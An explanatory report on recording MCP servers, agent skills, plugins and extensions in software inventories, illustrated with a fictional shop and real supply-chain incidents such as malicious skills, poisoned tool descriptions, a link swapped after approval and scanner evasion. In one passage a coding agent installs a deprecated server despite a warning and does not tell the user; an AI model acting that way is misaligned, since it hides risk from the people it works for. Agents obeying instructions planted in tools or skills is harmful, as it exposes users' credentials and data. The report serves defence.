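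Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi guessed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, including the harmless versions. Because of those versions, and because one organisation can download a package many times, the number of victims could be much lower than 300.

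### Fake servers on GitHub

Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* points out that users could have avoided the Postmark attack by taking the genuine server from GitHub. A year later, a report from the security company Apiiro showed that servers on GitHub can also be fake. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (3 December 2026) describes two servers that posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster and offered to check how many reward points a trader had earned.

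When Apiiro started one of the servers on an isolated Windows machine, the server downloaded malware within about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool. The malware stole data from the computer and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one belonging to the attackers. The attackers did not need to manipulate the model, and asking the user to approve each tool call would not have stopped the attack.

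An inventory program has to start a local server to get its manifest, and starting one of these malicious servers would have infected the machine. The shop should check the publisher first, then start an unfamiliar server only on an isolated machine to collect its manifest.

An SBOM tool that looks for packages would also have missed both servers, because users copied them directly from GitHub. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) confirms that the attackers put nothing on npm or PyPI. The entry for a server like this needs the repository's address and the commit, just like the entry for a downloaded model. The publisher would again have been the best clue, since neither exchange owned the GitHub account.

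The attackers had made the account look popular. Apiiro judged that 1,222 of the 1,319 GitHub accounts that had starred, copied or commented on their repositories came from a batch of fakes. A bot made nearly all the edits to make the projects look active. One of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried. Stars and recent activity are therefore poor evidence to enter in the inventory row that records how the shop checked a publisher.

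The attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 since February. Only two of the 36 repositories were MCP servers, so those two may account for little of that money. The rest offered trading programs and similar lures. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by 26 November.

### Surveys of public servers

OX Security collected 15,465 servers from five public registries and reduced them to 5,095 different hostnames, the names of the machines or services they run on. It then looked up where each hostname led.

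| Finding | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| No longer leads anywhere | 2.3% | 117 |
| Passes through a service for sharing a personal computer | 0.45% | 23 |
| In China | 0.4% | 19 |
| In Russia | 0.4% | 18 |
| On an expired domain that anyone can register | 0.1% | 6 |

OX cites this as evidence that the registries do no vetting, but the findings are about locations and domain names, and most are not faults. A server in Germany, for example, is foreign only to companies based elsewhere. The survey also doesn't show how many people use each server. OX sells security products, and its article advertises a longer report and a webinar.

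The six expired domains are the most worrying result. A stranger could register one for $4 to $12 a year and receive requests from every agent that still had the old address. The server's name and address would match the inventory, and the new owner could copy the old manifest so that its hash matched too. But the domain's registration date would be different, so the shop could detect the change by recording that date for each remote server and checking it regularly.

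Other surveys have examined code. In June 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, searched GitHub, kept 17,845 projects that looked like real MCP servers, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model review each one. This method can cover far more code than people could read, but it cannot check what a remote server runs. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports a more careful count of 253 verified flaws in 118 servers. That is about two flaws per affected server, which suggests that a company with several dozen servers should expect to search its inventory for MCP flaws fairly often.

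A company may also have servers that nobody chose. Glow Labs, the research team of another security company, read transcripts of real work sessions and found coding agents installing abandoned servers. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes a user who needed a server for GitHub. The agent installed an old sample server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The same thing happened with several agents and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

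In 98% of the sessions, the agent seems to have recalled the name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. Glow Labs looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose one. The packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so the number of people affected is probably far smaller.

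Four of the flaws in the abandoned servers are serious. The worst lets an attacker who can influence the agent's input run any command on the machine, even though the user approved only web browsing. The maintainers stopped work on that server in May 2025 and will not fix the flaw. Nobody has seen an attack that uses it.

Inventories work poorly in this case. Coding agents often start these servers with npx, a command that downloads a package and runs it without adding it to the project's list of dependencies, so a scanner that reads the list misses the server. Even if the server is in the inventory, a search of vulnerability databases won't find the four flaws, because they have no entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue. The shop's table therefore has a row for whether somebody still maintains the server, but a person or program has to act on it. In one session, the agent looked up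 the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

### What the official registry checks

Several of these cases depend on who published a server, which MCP's official registry checks. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes a catalogue backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory PulseMCP. Each record holds the server's name, where to find it and how to start it, but not its code. The registry was still in preview in July 2026, and its maintainers warned that they might reset its data.

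A server's name in the registry begins with its owner's identity. Only someone who can log in to the GitHub account larkmail can publish under io.github.larkmail, and only someone who controls the domain larkmail.example can publish under example.larkmail. StackOne, a software company, says in its guide to getting listed that if a name is based on a domain, the server's remote address must also be on that domain.

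The registry also checks that the publisher controls the package. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains that an npm package must contain the server's registry name, which only the package's owner can add. Without this check, anyone could claim somebody else's package in a registry record.

These checks would have made the Postmark impostor easier to recognise. The developer could have registered the package under io.github.phanpak but not under Postmark's domain. A careful reader would have noticed the difference, but an agent or a hurried programmer searching for "postmark" might not have.

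| Question | Does the registry check it? |
|---|---|
| Does the publisher control the account or domain in the server's name? | Yes |
| Does the publisher control the package? | Yes, for npm, Python, NuGet and container packages |
| Does the file match its published hash? | No; one format, MCPB, requires a hash, but the user's software has to check it |
| Is the code malicious? | No; it leaves this to package registries and marketplaces |
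| Does the manifest contain hidden instructions? | No |
| Does a remote server run the code its publisher describes? | No |

OX wants marketplaces to add vetting, code signing and checks on where a server comes from. The official registry already does much of this checking of origins, but most people will see its records through other companies' marketplaces. The Model Context Protocol project expects those marketplaces to copy the records regularly and add their own ratings and security checks, and does not intend agents to read the registry directly. Marketplaces can also list servers that never went through the official checks.

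Such listings can be dangerous. Island, a security company, found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories posing as MCP servers or agent skills, which had over 600 listings across public registries and catalogues. In an attack that Straiker investigated in early 2026, victims could find a malicious copy of a server for the Oura health-tracking ring through both an MCP registry and GitHub. If the shop finds a server in a marketplace, it should look up the official record and copy the verified name into its inventory. It should also record the marketplace, so that it can find every server it got there if the marketplace turns out to vet its listings poorly.

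## Recording skills, plugins and extensions

An MCP server is a separate program that an agent can use only through the tools the server lists. Skills, plugins and extensions are installed in the agent's own environment. Installing a skill copies a folder of instructions and scripts onto the agent's computer, and the agent reads the instructions and runs the scripts. A plugin is a package that adds functions to an agent and may contain several skills. An extension adds functions to a program the agent runs in, such as a code editor.

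According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Skill Security (Preview)*, every skill has a main file called SKILL.md and may also include scripts, prompts and configuration files. A reviewer has to read these together. A script that deletes old files could be harmless until the agent follows an instruction in SKILL.md to run it on the wrong folder. Even a skill with no scripts can be dangerous, because the agent may carry out a command that appears only in the written instructions.

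These packages usually run with the user's permissions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, run with all of the agent's privileges. Trellix, a security company, says OpenClaw reads local files and runs commands without a sandbox. A skill that converts currencies could therefore read saved passwords. A local MCP server can have the same access, but a remote one cannot open files on the shop's machine by itself.

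Many extensions also update themselves, so the code that a programmer approved on Monday may not be the code running on Thursday.

### What an entry needs

Suppose the shop got its refund skill from a public marketplace, and its programmers use Finchcode, a fictional editor extension. The entries could look like this.

| Field | Refund skill | Finchcode |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The GitHub account "orla-tools" | Finchcode Ltd |
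| Marketplace | skills.example | The editor's built-in marketplace |
| Version | Commit 7d20…e91b | 3.2.0 |
| Hash of the download | None, because the installer copied a folder | c815…04af |
| Hash of the whole folder | 2f9a…b6d3 | 90be…771c |
| Outside links | One, to a page of exchange rates | The maker's update server |
| Declared capabilities | None | Read and edit project files, run commands |
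| Update setting | Manual | Automatic |
| Installed | 2 November, on the agent's server | 5 October, on three laptops |

A folder hash works like the combined hash for the returns policy, except that the list also includes the file names. It has to leave out logs and other files that the skill writes as it runs, or the hash would change every day. The shop should exclude as few files as possible, since an attacker could hide something among the excluded files.

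The row for declared capabilities will often be empty. Bhardwaj found that OpenClaw's marketplace did not require publishers to declare any, and that nothing formally limits what Anthropic's skills can do once they are running. A declaration is still useful because a reviewer can check the skill against it. If the declaration lists only reading orders but the skill contains a script that opens network connections, the reviewer has a reason to reject the skill.

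An inventory program should search the agent's folders for installed packages, because staff may not know about all of them. Zahn mentions in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that Postman, a program for testing web interfaces, recently added itself to Claude Code without permission.

### A bill of materials for skills

Bhardwaj proposes an inventory specifically for skills, the Agent Skill Bill of Materials (ASBoM). A program called SkillFortify produces it in CycloneDX format. SkillFortify also produces a *lockfile*, a record of the exact versions chosen, which lets someone repeat the installation later. Each lockfile entry includes the limits on versions and capabilities, the result of SkillFortify's analysis and a trust score.

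The trust score combines evidence about a skill's origin, behaviour, community and history. Scores multiply along a chain of dependencies, so a skill that scores 0.9 and depends on one that scores 0.8 ends up with 0.72. A skill's score also falls over time if nobody maintains it. The community evidence is the weakest, because attackers can buy or fake popularity, as they did for the fake MCP servers on GitHub.

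SkillFortify chooses versions by treating the installation as a SAT problem, in which a solver looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy every rule in a list. Suppose the refund skill needs a currency skill. Version 2.0 of the currency skill only reads data, while version 2.1 also writes files. The shop allows only reading. Let *r* be true if the shop installs the refund skill, *a* if it installs currency 2.0, and *b* if it installs currency 2.1.

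| Rule | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The shop wants the refund skill | r |
| The refund skill needs one of the currency versions | r → (a ∨ b) |
| The two currency versions cannot run side by side | ¬(a ∧ b) |
| Version 2.1 exceeds the shop's limit | ¬b |

The only solution installs the refund skill and currency 2.0. A package manager that always takes the newest version would have picked 2.1. If the publisher later deleted 2.0, the rules would have no solution and the installation would stop until someone at the shop decided what to do. Bhardwaj proves that any solution respects both the version rules and the capability limits. The solver takes a median of 27 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes.

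The limits are useful only if SkillFortify can determine what each skill can do, so it analyses the skill's contents and classifies its access to each resource as none, read, write or admin. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes cannot exceed its declared capabilities, provided the analysis models everything relevant. But a skill can still do harm within those capabilities. If the currency skill declares network access, it could use that access to send customer records to a stranger.

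Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious skills that are flagged. With a precision of 100%, an F1 of 96.15% means a recall of about 92.6%, so SkillFortify caught about 250 of the 270 malicious skills.

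These are good results on known kinds of attack, but they support ordinary scanning more than the formal method. On this benchmark, SkillFortify's analysis of how data flows through a skill caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. The malicious examples came from an earlier attack campaign and a collection of malicious tools that researchers had built, so the test doesn't measure how well SkillFortify would detect new kinds of attack. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but the true rate could still be about 1%, or more than 100 false alarms on a marketplace with 10,700 skills.

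### Malicious skills on the OpenClaw marketplace

In late January and early February 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, in a campaign researchers call ClawHavoc. The skills delivered AMOS, a program that steals passwords and other credentials. ClawHub did not require a formal review or a signature, and users could install a skill with one command.

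Trend Micro, another security company, examined a skill whose instructions led to a harmful command from an outside server. Depending on the model, OpenClaw might run the command directly, or the user might have to copy and paste it. The attack relied on the skill's written instructions, which a scanner that checks only program files would not have read.

Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on the marketplace, and traced 335 of them to this campaign. By mid-February, Koi's count had risen to 824 and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, counted 1,184 malicious packages in the marketplace's historical repository. Bhardwaj gives all these figures, which count malicious skills regardless of how many people installed or used them.

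ClawHub also had an unusually high share of malicious skills at the time. Koi's first count put it at 12%, while a survey of 98,380 skills on several platforms, cited by Bhardwaj, confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. A different survey found at least one security flaw in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. The two surveys measure different things, since most skills with a flaw come from honest authors, but Bhardwaj treats them as supporting each other.

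The problem continued after the campaign ended. In *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported more cases in June, including two skills that stole data from Macs. VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 submitted skills by October, according to its report *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

### A link that changed after approval

Two researchers at AIR, a company that sells security products, built a skill that could turn malicious without any change to its files. They presented the skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to create a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool, after a short interview about the user's brand. AIR got it into popular marketplaces, advertised it, and published a report on the experiment on 22 June 2026.

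Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, read the file and found no malicious code. The file directed the agent to follow an online documentation page, install any missing software and avoid bothering the user with technical details. An honest author might give the same instructions for a new tool. But the documentation's address, which looked like one owned by the makers of Stitch, belonged to AIR.

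The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a skill with a link that at first led to Google's real documentation. The skill passed scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and the major skill registries. After many people had installed it, AIR changed the linked page so that it directed agents to download and run a script.

| Stage | Page behind the link | Hash of the skill folder |
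|---|---|---|
| Review | Google's documentation | 6ac1…38f0 |
| Installation | Google's documentation | 6ac1…38f0 |
| After the change | Instructions to run a script | 6ac1…38f0 |

The hashes in the table are invented, but the real hash would also have stayed the same, because it covers the address in the file, not the page at that address. A company that compared the hash every night would have confirmed only that it still had the skill its reviewer had approved.

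A review tool that stores approvals has the same weakness. Palo Alto Networks' *Trust and Remove Trusted Skills* explains that trusting a skill means approving one exact fingerprint. Later scans of that version pass automatically, even if they find a serious problem, which saves reviewers from dismissing the same false alarm every day. Any change to the skill produces a new fingerprint, but the change in AIR's test happened outside the files that the fingerprint covers.

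The shop can avoid this by saving a copy of the documentation in the skill's folder and deleting the link. The folder hash then covers everything the agent reads. But the copy goes out of date, which matters for new software whose commands change often. If the shop needs the live page, it can record a hash of the page and have a person check any change before the agent reads it. It should also record who owns each linked domain, which would have given a reviewer a chance to notice that Google did not own the domain linked in AIR's skill.

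By AIR's own count, the skill reached 26,000 agents, but the figure doesn't show how many of them followed the changed page. The public learned of the test from AIR's report, and Hoppe found the skill still available on GitHub in September, three months later.

Links can also become dangerous when the skill's author is honest. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes placeholder web addresses in skills that redirected some visitors to scams. The company Manifold Security found the same domains in 359,000 files on GitHub. An inventory should therefore include every address in a skill, even one that looks like an example.

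### Clones that turned malicious

In August 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, reported attacks through skills.sh, a directory run by the web hosting company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had many downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

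This time the skill's own text changed, so its folder hash would have changed. Pinning the harmless version would have kept the new instructions out, as it would have with postmark-mcp. With automatic updates, a clone could turn malicious before anyone read the new text, on every machine that had it installed.

One family of skills had 1.7 million installs in total, but this count can include many repeats, as can the download counts for MCP servers. TechRadar's report gives no date for the change, so it is unclear how many installs included the malicious instructions. Zenity could not say how many people the attack affected.

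The researchers also found hundreds of empty packages that seemed to reserve names for later attacks. A scanner will find nothing harmful in an empty package, so if a marketplace reviews only the first version of each skill, an attacker can get an empty package approved and add the harmful instructions later.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but users still have to delete the copies on their machines. A company can use an inventory to find which machines to clean.

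### The altered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under Anthropic's name. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for Cursor. Fireworks had exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it, and the attacker used the key to copy records of old coding sessions. A few of these records still contained passwords or keys, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and steal a credential for the marketplace's storage.

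Cursor's marketplace caches extensions from Open VSX, a public registry. The attacker put the malicious files directly into that cache. Neither Anthropic's own release nor the copy on Open VSX changed. A year earlier, the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, had announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that it would scan extensions automatically when developers published them, but the malicious copies never went through that scan.

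The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) quotes the security group OpenSourceMalware, which found 66 lines added ahead of the extension's genuine code. An inventory would still have listed the right extension and publisher, with a believable version number. Vetting Anthropic carefully would not have helped, because the company that delivered the extension had lost control of its files. Before anyone reported the change, the only ways to detect it would have been to compare the extension's hash with one from another source, such as Open VSX, or to have Cursor's editor check a signature from Anthropic.

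The added code sent details about the computer to the attacker, added a key that would let the attacker log in remotely, and tried to open a connection for that login. Cursor's *Security notice*, its first statement about the attack, says the last step failed on most Macs and Windows machines because the extension lacked administrator rights.

The *exposure window*, when people could install the bad version, lasted from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. Cursor says at most 5,000 people may have received it. OpenSourceMalware disclosed the attack publicly, and Cursor removed the files and took the whole marketplace offline. Anthropic released version 2.1.314 by the next day.

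Someone whose extension updated automatically could have received the malicious copy without choosing to install anything. If the company took inventory only on Mondays, it would have recorded an earlier version on 26 October and perhaps 2.1.314 on 2 November, and missed the malicious version in between. The later entry would also look reassuring, although Cursor warned that the malware left separate scripts that could keep running after the user removed the extension. The company needs to record every installation of a self-updating component as it happens.

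In its first notice, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 and reported no evidence that other versions were affected. In November, it added 2.1.312. A company that searched its inventories in October and found nothing therefore had to search again for 2.1.312.

The notice included hashes of two altered download packages, one for Macs and one for Windows. A company that had kept only a hash of the installed folder could not have compared it directly with these. That is the main reason to have both rows in the shop's inventory.

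### Fake improved skills and plugins

On 26 November, AIR reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony, which had been running since July. An attacker published "improved" versions of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code and other coding agents, including one called ponytail. Zahn explains that the copies worked like the originals but also installed a Windows program that steals passwords.

Each copy contained the genuine updater for Notepad++, a text editor, renamed but still validly signed by its maker. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, which installed the password stealer. A signature check on the updater would have passed, and a hash check of SKILL.md alone might have passed too. The shop can detect a change like this only by hashing every file. A list of the files would also help, because a reviewer could ask why written instructions include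 a Windows program.

AIR counted 487 repositories that still carried the malware. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 413 were forks, meaning copies of another repository, and 20 belonged to real developers whose projects the attacker had altered with a stolen access token. The total doesn't measure how many computers were infected. Deleting the attacker's original GitHub account had not removed the copies.

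An unfamiliar publisher would have been a clue for most of these repositories. But the publisher was genuine for the 20 stolen projects, as it appeared to be in the Cursor case. For the stolen projects, a pinned commit from before the theft would have been safer. Waiting a few days before accepting any update, a common precaution, would not have been enough against a campaign that lasted four months. It might have prevented infection in the Cursor case if the wait started when the file appeared in the marketplace. If the wait started when Anthropic released that version number, an altered copy of an older version could have got through.

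### What marketplace approval is worth

On 29 November, three days after AIR's report, skills.sh still listed a fake ponytail skill with passes from three security scanners. In an experiment published in June, the security consultancy Trail of Bits had already got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners then built into skills.sh. According to Zahn, the researchers used standard tricks and usually needed less than an hour.

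These scanners mostly look for patterns from earlier attacks, so an attacker can keep rewriting a skill until it passes. Bhardwaj describes a test in which VirusTotal missed most of a set of malicious tools for agents, and quotes Cisco's own warning that "no findings does not mean no risk". Scanning is still worthwhile because it can remove known malware with little effort. But the shop should record each pass with the scanner's name, the date and the folder hash, and scan the skill again when the scanner's maker adds new patterns.

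A reviewer can learn more by asking what a skill authorises the agent to do. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* audits a skill much like AIR's that also uses Stitch to build landing pages. It does not object to the skill's purpose, but warns that the agent can install software and use an access key before the user has clearly approved. It recommends making the agent ask first and installing a specific version of the software for that project only. Those limits would have given a user in AIR's test a chance to stop the installation, even though every scanner had approved the file.

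## Recording permissions and the links between components

The shop's inventory lists a publisher, version, hashes and installation date for both the email server and the refund skill. These details don't show how much damage either component could do if it became malicious. To work that out, the shop also has to record which tools each component can call, which credentials it can use and what those credentials give access to.

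### The inventory as a graph

A graph consists of *nodes* and the *edges*, or links, that join them. In the shop's graph, the nodes are components, credentials and data stores, and the links are of three kinds. A program "depends on" another component if it runs that component's code or follows that component's instructions as its own. It "can call" any component it can send requests to, and it "can read" anything whose contents it can retrieve. A credential's links lead to whatever the credential gives access to.

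Suppose the shop keeps the email server in a sandbox, where it can read its own token but none of tillflow's files. A small program issues refunds and requires a manager's approval for any over £50. These are the main links.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Tillflow | depends on | Template library, refund skill |
| Tillflow | can call | Email server, order-database server, refund program |
| Tillflow | can read | Returns-policy index, saved notes, orders-read-key |
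| Email server | can read | support-mail-token |
| support-mail-token | can read | Support mailbox |
| Order-database server, orders-read-key | can read | Order records |
| Refund program | can read | payments-key |
| payments-key | can call | Payment service |

Existing inventories mostly cover the first row. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list has a dependency element, which records whether one piece of software includes another or largely derives from it. The list's data flow element could hold some of the other links, but a supplier can fill it with a written description, which a program can't search reliably. The shop could instead keep its permissions in a separate graph. One of SPDX's listed uses is connecting its graphs to other kinds of graph.

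To find what a malicious component could affect, a program starts at that component and keeps following links until it finds nothing new:

```
found = [start]
to_check = [start]
while to_check is not empty:
    remove one item from to_check and call it x
    for each y that x can call, that x can read, or that depends on x:
        if y is not in found:
            add y to found and to to_check
```

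The search follows "depends on" links backwards because a malicious library harms the programs that use it. The last test stops the search from looping when two components can call each other.

The search from the email server reaches the mail token, then the support mailbox, and stops. The search from the refund skill reaches tillflow, which depends on the skill, and then everything tillflow can call or read.

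| | From the email server | From the refund skill |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | None | Tillflow, email server, order-database server, refund program |
| Credentials | support-mail-token | support-mail-token, orders-read-key, payments-key |
| Data and services | Support mailbox | Support mailbox, order records, returns policy, saved notes, payment service |
| Total | 2 | 12 |

The shop should therefore review changes to the refund skill more carefully than changes to the email server. A search starting from the template library, which nobody at the shop chose, finds the same 12 items.

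But the first result understates the risk, because the model also reads the email server's tool descriptions. In the Invariant Labs experiment, a malicious server's tool description changed how Cursor used another server's email tool. If the shop adds a link from the email server to tillflow for this kind of influence, the search finds 11 items instead of two. The server can always read its own token, but hidden instructions work only if the model follows them, so the shop should label such links and run the search with and without them. The search without them finds the two items the email server can certainly reach, and the search with them finds the worst case of 11.

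The second result overstates the danger in one respect. The refund skill reaches the payments key only through the refund program, so it could use the key but not copy it, and it couldn't pay anyone £5,000 without a manager's approval. It could still issue 40 refunds of £49, a total of £1,960. The link to the refund program should record the program's limits, and the shop might decide to add a daily maximum after seeing them.

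The search can also show the effect of a change before the shop makes it. If the shop replaces the mail token with one that can only send, the mailbox disappears from the email server's results. The server would still have access to every message it sends, as postmark-mcp did.

These searches find what could happen. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM that also includes what an agent did while running, and builds one for OpenClaw. An auditor can start from a suspicious event and trace its effects on later decisions, actions, saved memories and other agents. Suppose a malicious refund skill saves a false note today and the agent uses it next month. The shop's permission graph shows that this is possible, but confirming that it happened requires a record of the agent's activity.

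### AgentRiskBOM

In AgentRiskBOM, published in June 2026, Dutta and Moharir propose a standard record of what an agent may do. The record refers to existing inventories for packages and models and adds its own fields in ten groups. The shop's record might include these entries.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Support agent, owned by the customer-service team |
| Model | Claude Haiku 5.5, hosted by Anthropic |
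| Prompt and policy | Hash of the system prompt, and who approves edits |
| Tools | "Send email", which can send messages outside the shop |
| Memory and data | Saved notes with personal data, kept for a year |
| Orchestration | Tillflow, at most 20 steps per request |
| Autonomy and authority | Refunds up to £50 without approval; emergency stop |
| Links to other agents | None |
| Audit | Logs of tool calls, but not of changes to memory |
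| Provenance | Who compiled the record, when, and a signature |

Whoever compiles the record can mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another inventory. The owner doesn't have to disclose prompts or passwords.

A program then computes a risk score from six inputs: the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to the outside world, how long its memory lasts, and weak governance, such as missing logs, missing approval steps or credentials with excessive permissions. Dutta and Moharir intend the score to help reviewers choose which agents to examine first, and they warn against using it to certify an agent as safe.

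The record was filled in for 13 open-source agents, including coding assistants, agents that search documents, and systems of several agents. Seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. The average score was 53.5 out of 100. AutoGPT, which works through multi-step tasks largely by itself, scored highest at 71.

To test the scores, Dutta and Moharir calculated them again with a different formula. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", to only six of the 13 agents. A company could reasonably use the ranking to decide which agents to review first, but if it blocked every agent labelled "high", the choice of formula would heavily affect which agents were blocked.

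AgentRiskBOM had the fields needed to recognise every applicable risk in a library of 52 scenarios, while ordinary SBOMs had the fields for 10.5% of those risks and AI inventories for 20.9%. But the scenarios, like the 16 capabilities, favour what the format was built to record, and Dutta and Moharir did not test whether reviewers make better decisions when they use AgentRiskBOM.

They also made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program identified all 33. Comparing two structured files should find every difference between them. It is harder to make sure that someone updates the record when the agent changes, and the experiment didn't test this.

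Dutta and Moharir found that these agents keep little evidence of what they do. They scored each agent out of 100 on whether an investigator could reconstruct a harmful action afterwards, based on its logs, how long they last and whether anyone could tamper with them. Coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that search documents averaged 21. Companies can add their own logging to open-source agents, so systems in use may score higher.

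### AgentFlow

AgentRiskBOM relies on people to describe their agents accurately. AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues published a month later, finds many of the links automatically by reading an agent's source code.

Most agent programs use a framework, a package like tillflow that supplies the standard parts. AgentFlow recognises 143 ways of defining or connecting those parts in five popular frameworks. It first finds the agents and their parts, then traces each name in the code back to its definition, so that a tool called "send_email" in an agent's list leads to the server behind it. Finally, it records which parts belong to each agent, which tools or other agents the agent can call, and how information can move between them.

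In one of the paper's examples, an agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email once a person approves. No function connects the web search to the email tool, so an ordinary program analyser would miss the link. AgentFlow's graph contains a path from the search results through both agents and the approval step to the email tool. A reviewer can see from this path that text from a hostile web page could influence an email, and that the person approving it has a chance to stop it.

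A reviewer can't see from a flat list of tools which agent may use which tool. In the 100-project comparison of inventory generators, AgentFlow recorded 1,008 links. Cisco's generator found 20 links between agents and models, while Drako's and Trusera's linked no agents to their components.

Wang and colleagues then ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. Half took about 14 seconds or less to analyze. AgentFlow flagged 238 projects (4.4%) as having prompt text that could influence a sensitive tool. Just over half of these projects had tools that could send data outside, and others had tools that could change files, query databases or run commands.

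Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73 as real risks. In 25 of the other 27, AgentFlow had traced the path correctly but was wrong about what the tool could do, for example by classifying a file reader as also able to delete files. It therefore traced the links correctly in 98 of the 100 reports, which matters more for an inventory than its 73% precision.

Researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report from AgentFlow, and found nine risks it had missed. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such agents might have about 90 overlooked risks. Most of the nine involved custom code that didn't follow the frameworks' usual patterns.

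AgentFlow reads only Python programs built on the five frameworks, so it can't analyse finished products such as Claude Code. Its graph also has no nodes for credentials. The shop's code might contain the name support-mail-token, but only the mail provider's settings show whether that token can read the mailbox or just send from it.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used credentials stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Salesloft, which owns Drift, sells it to businesses for chatting with visitors to their websites. Customers connect it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. For many of these connections, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one online service act in another without the user's password.

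According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then into Drift's cloud systems, and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The Record's *Salesloft* cites a Google analyst's figure of at least 700 victims. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* describes more than 700 customers as targets, but at least one of them, the identity company Okta, lost nothing.

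The attacker didn't need to manipulate Drift's model or send customers a malicious update, so a customer who checked versions and hashes every night would have had no warning.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, published a detailed account of its own losses. The attacker first logged in to the company's Salesforce system on 12 August and returned five days later to copy the text of its support cases, which took just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. It searched the stolen text, found 104 access tokens for its own services, and replaced them all.

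In a graph, one link would run from the Drift token to the support cases it could read, and a second from those cases to the other credentials they contained. Even a careful inventory would probably have omitted the second link, because Cloudflare had not asked customers to send tokens. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker was mainly looking for such credentials, which could give access to other systems.

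Salesloft at first indicated that the thefts affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on 28 August Google warned customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and OpenAI among the services whose tokens the attacker stole.

Customers could look up their connections on Drift's settings page, but Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. A company that had not copied the list by then would have had to check each outside service separately. This is a strong argument for keeping a record of integrations outside the product that uses them.

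Several customers' experiences show what such a record should include.

| Field | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| Each connected service, listed separately | Elastic's Salesforce system was unaffected, but its Drift Email connection exposed one mailbox |
| Who can cancel the credential | Salesloft cancelled OAuth tokens centrally, but customers had to cancel their own API keys |
| Whether the company still needs it | Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, but its token still worked in August |
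| Where it works from | Okta's Salesforce system rejected a stolen token because the request came from an unapproved address |
| What data it opens | Cloudflare's token opened support cases that contained other credentials |

Elastic, a software company, found a few emails with possible credentials in the exposed mailbox. Zscaler, a security company, had planned to cancel its old token at the end of August, after checking that nothing still used it. A record of when each credential was last used might have shortened that check, and cancelling the token in July would have prevented the theft.

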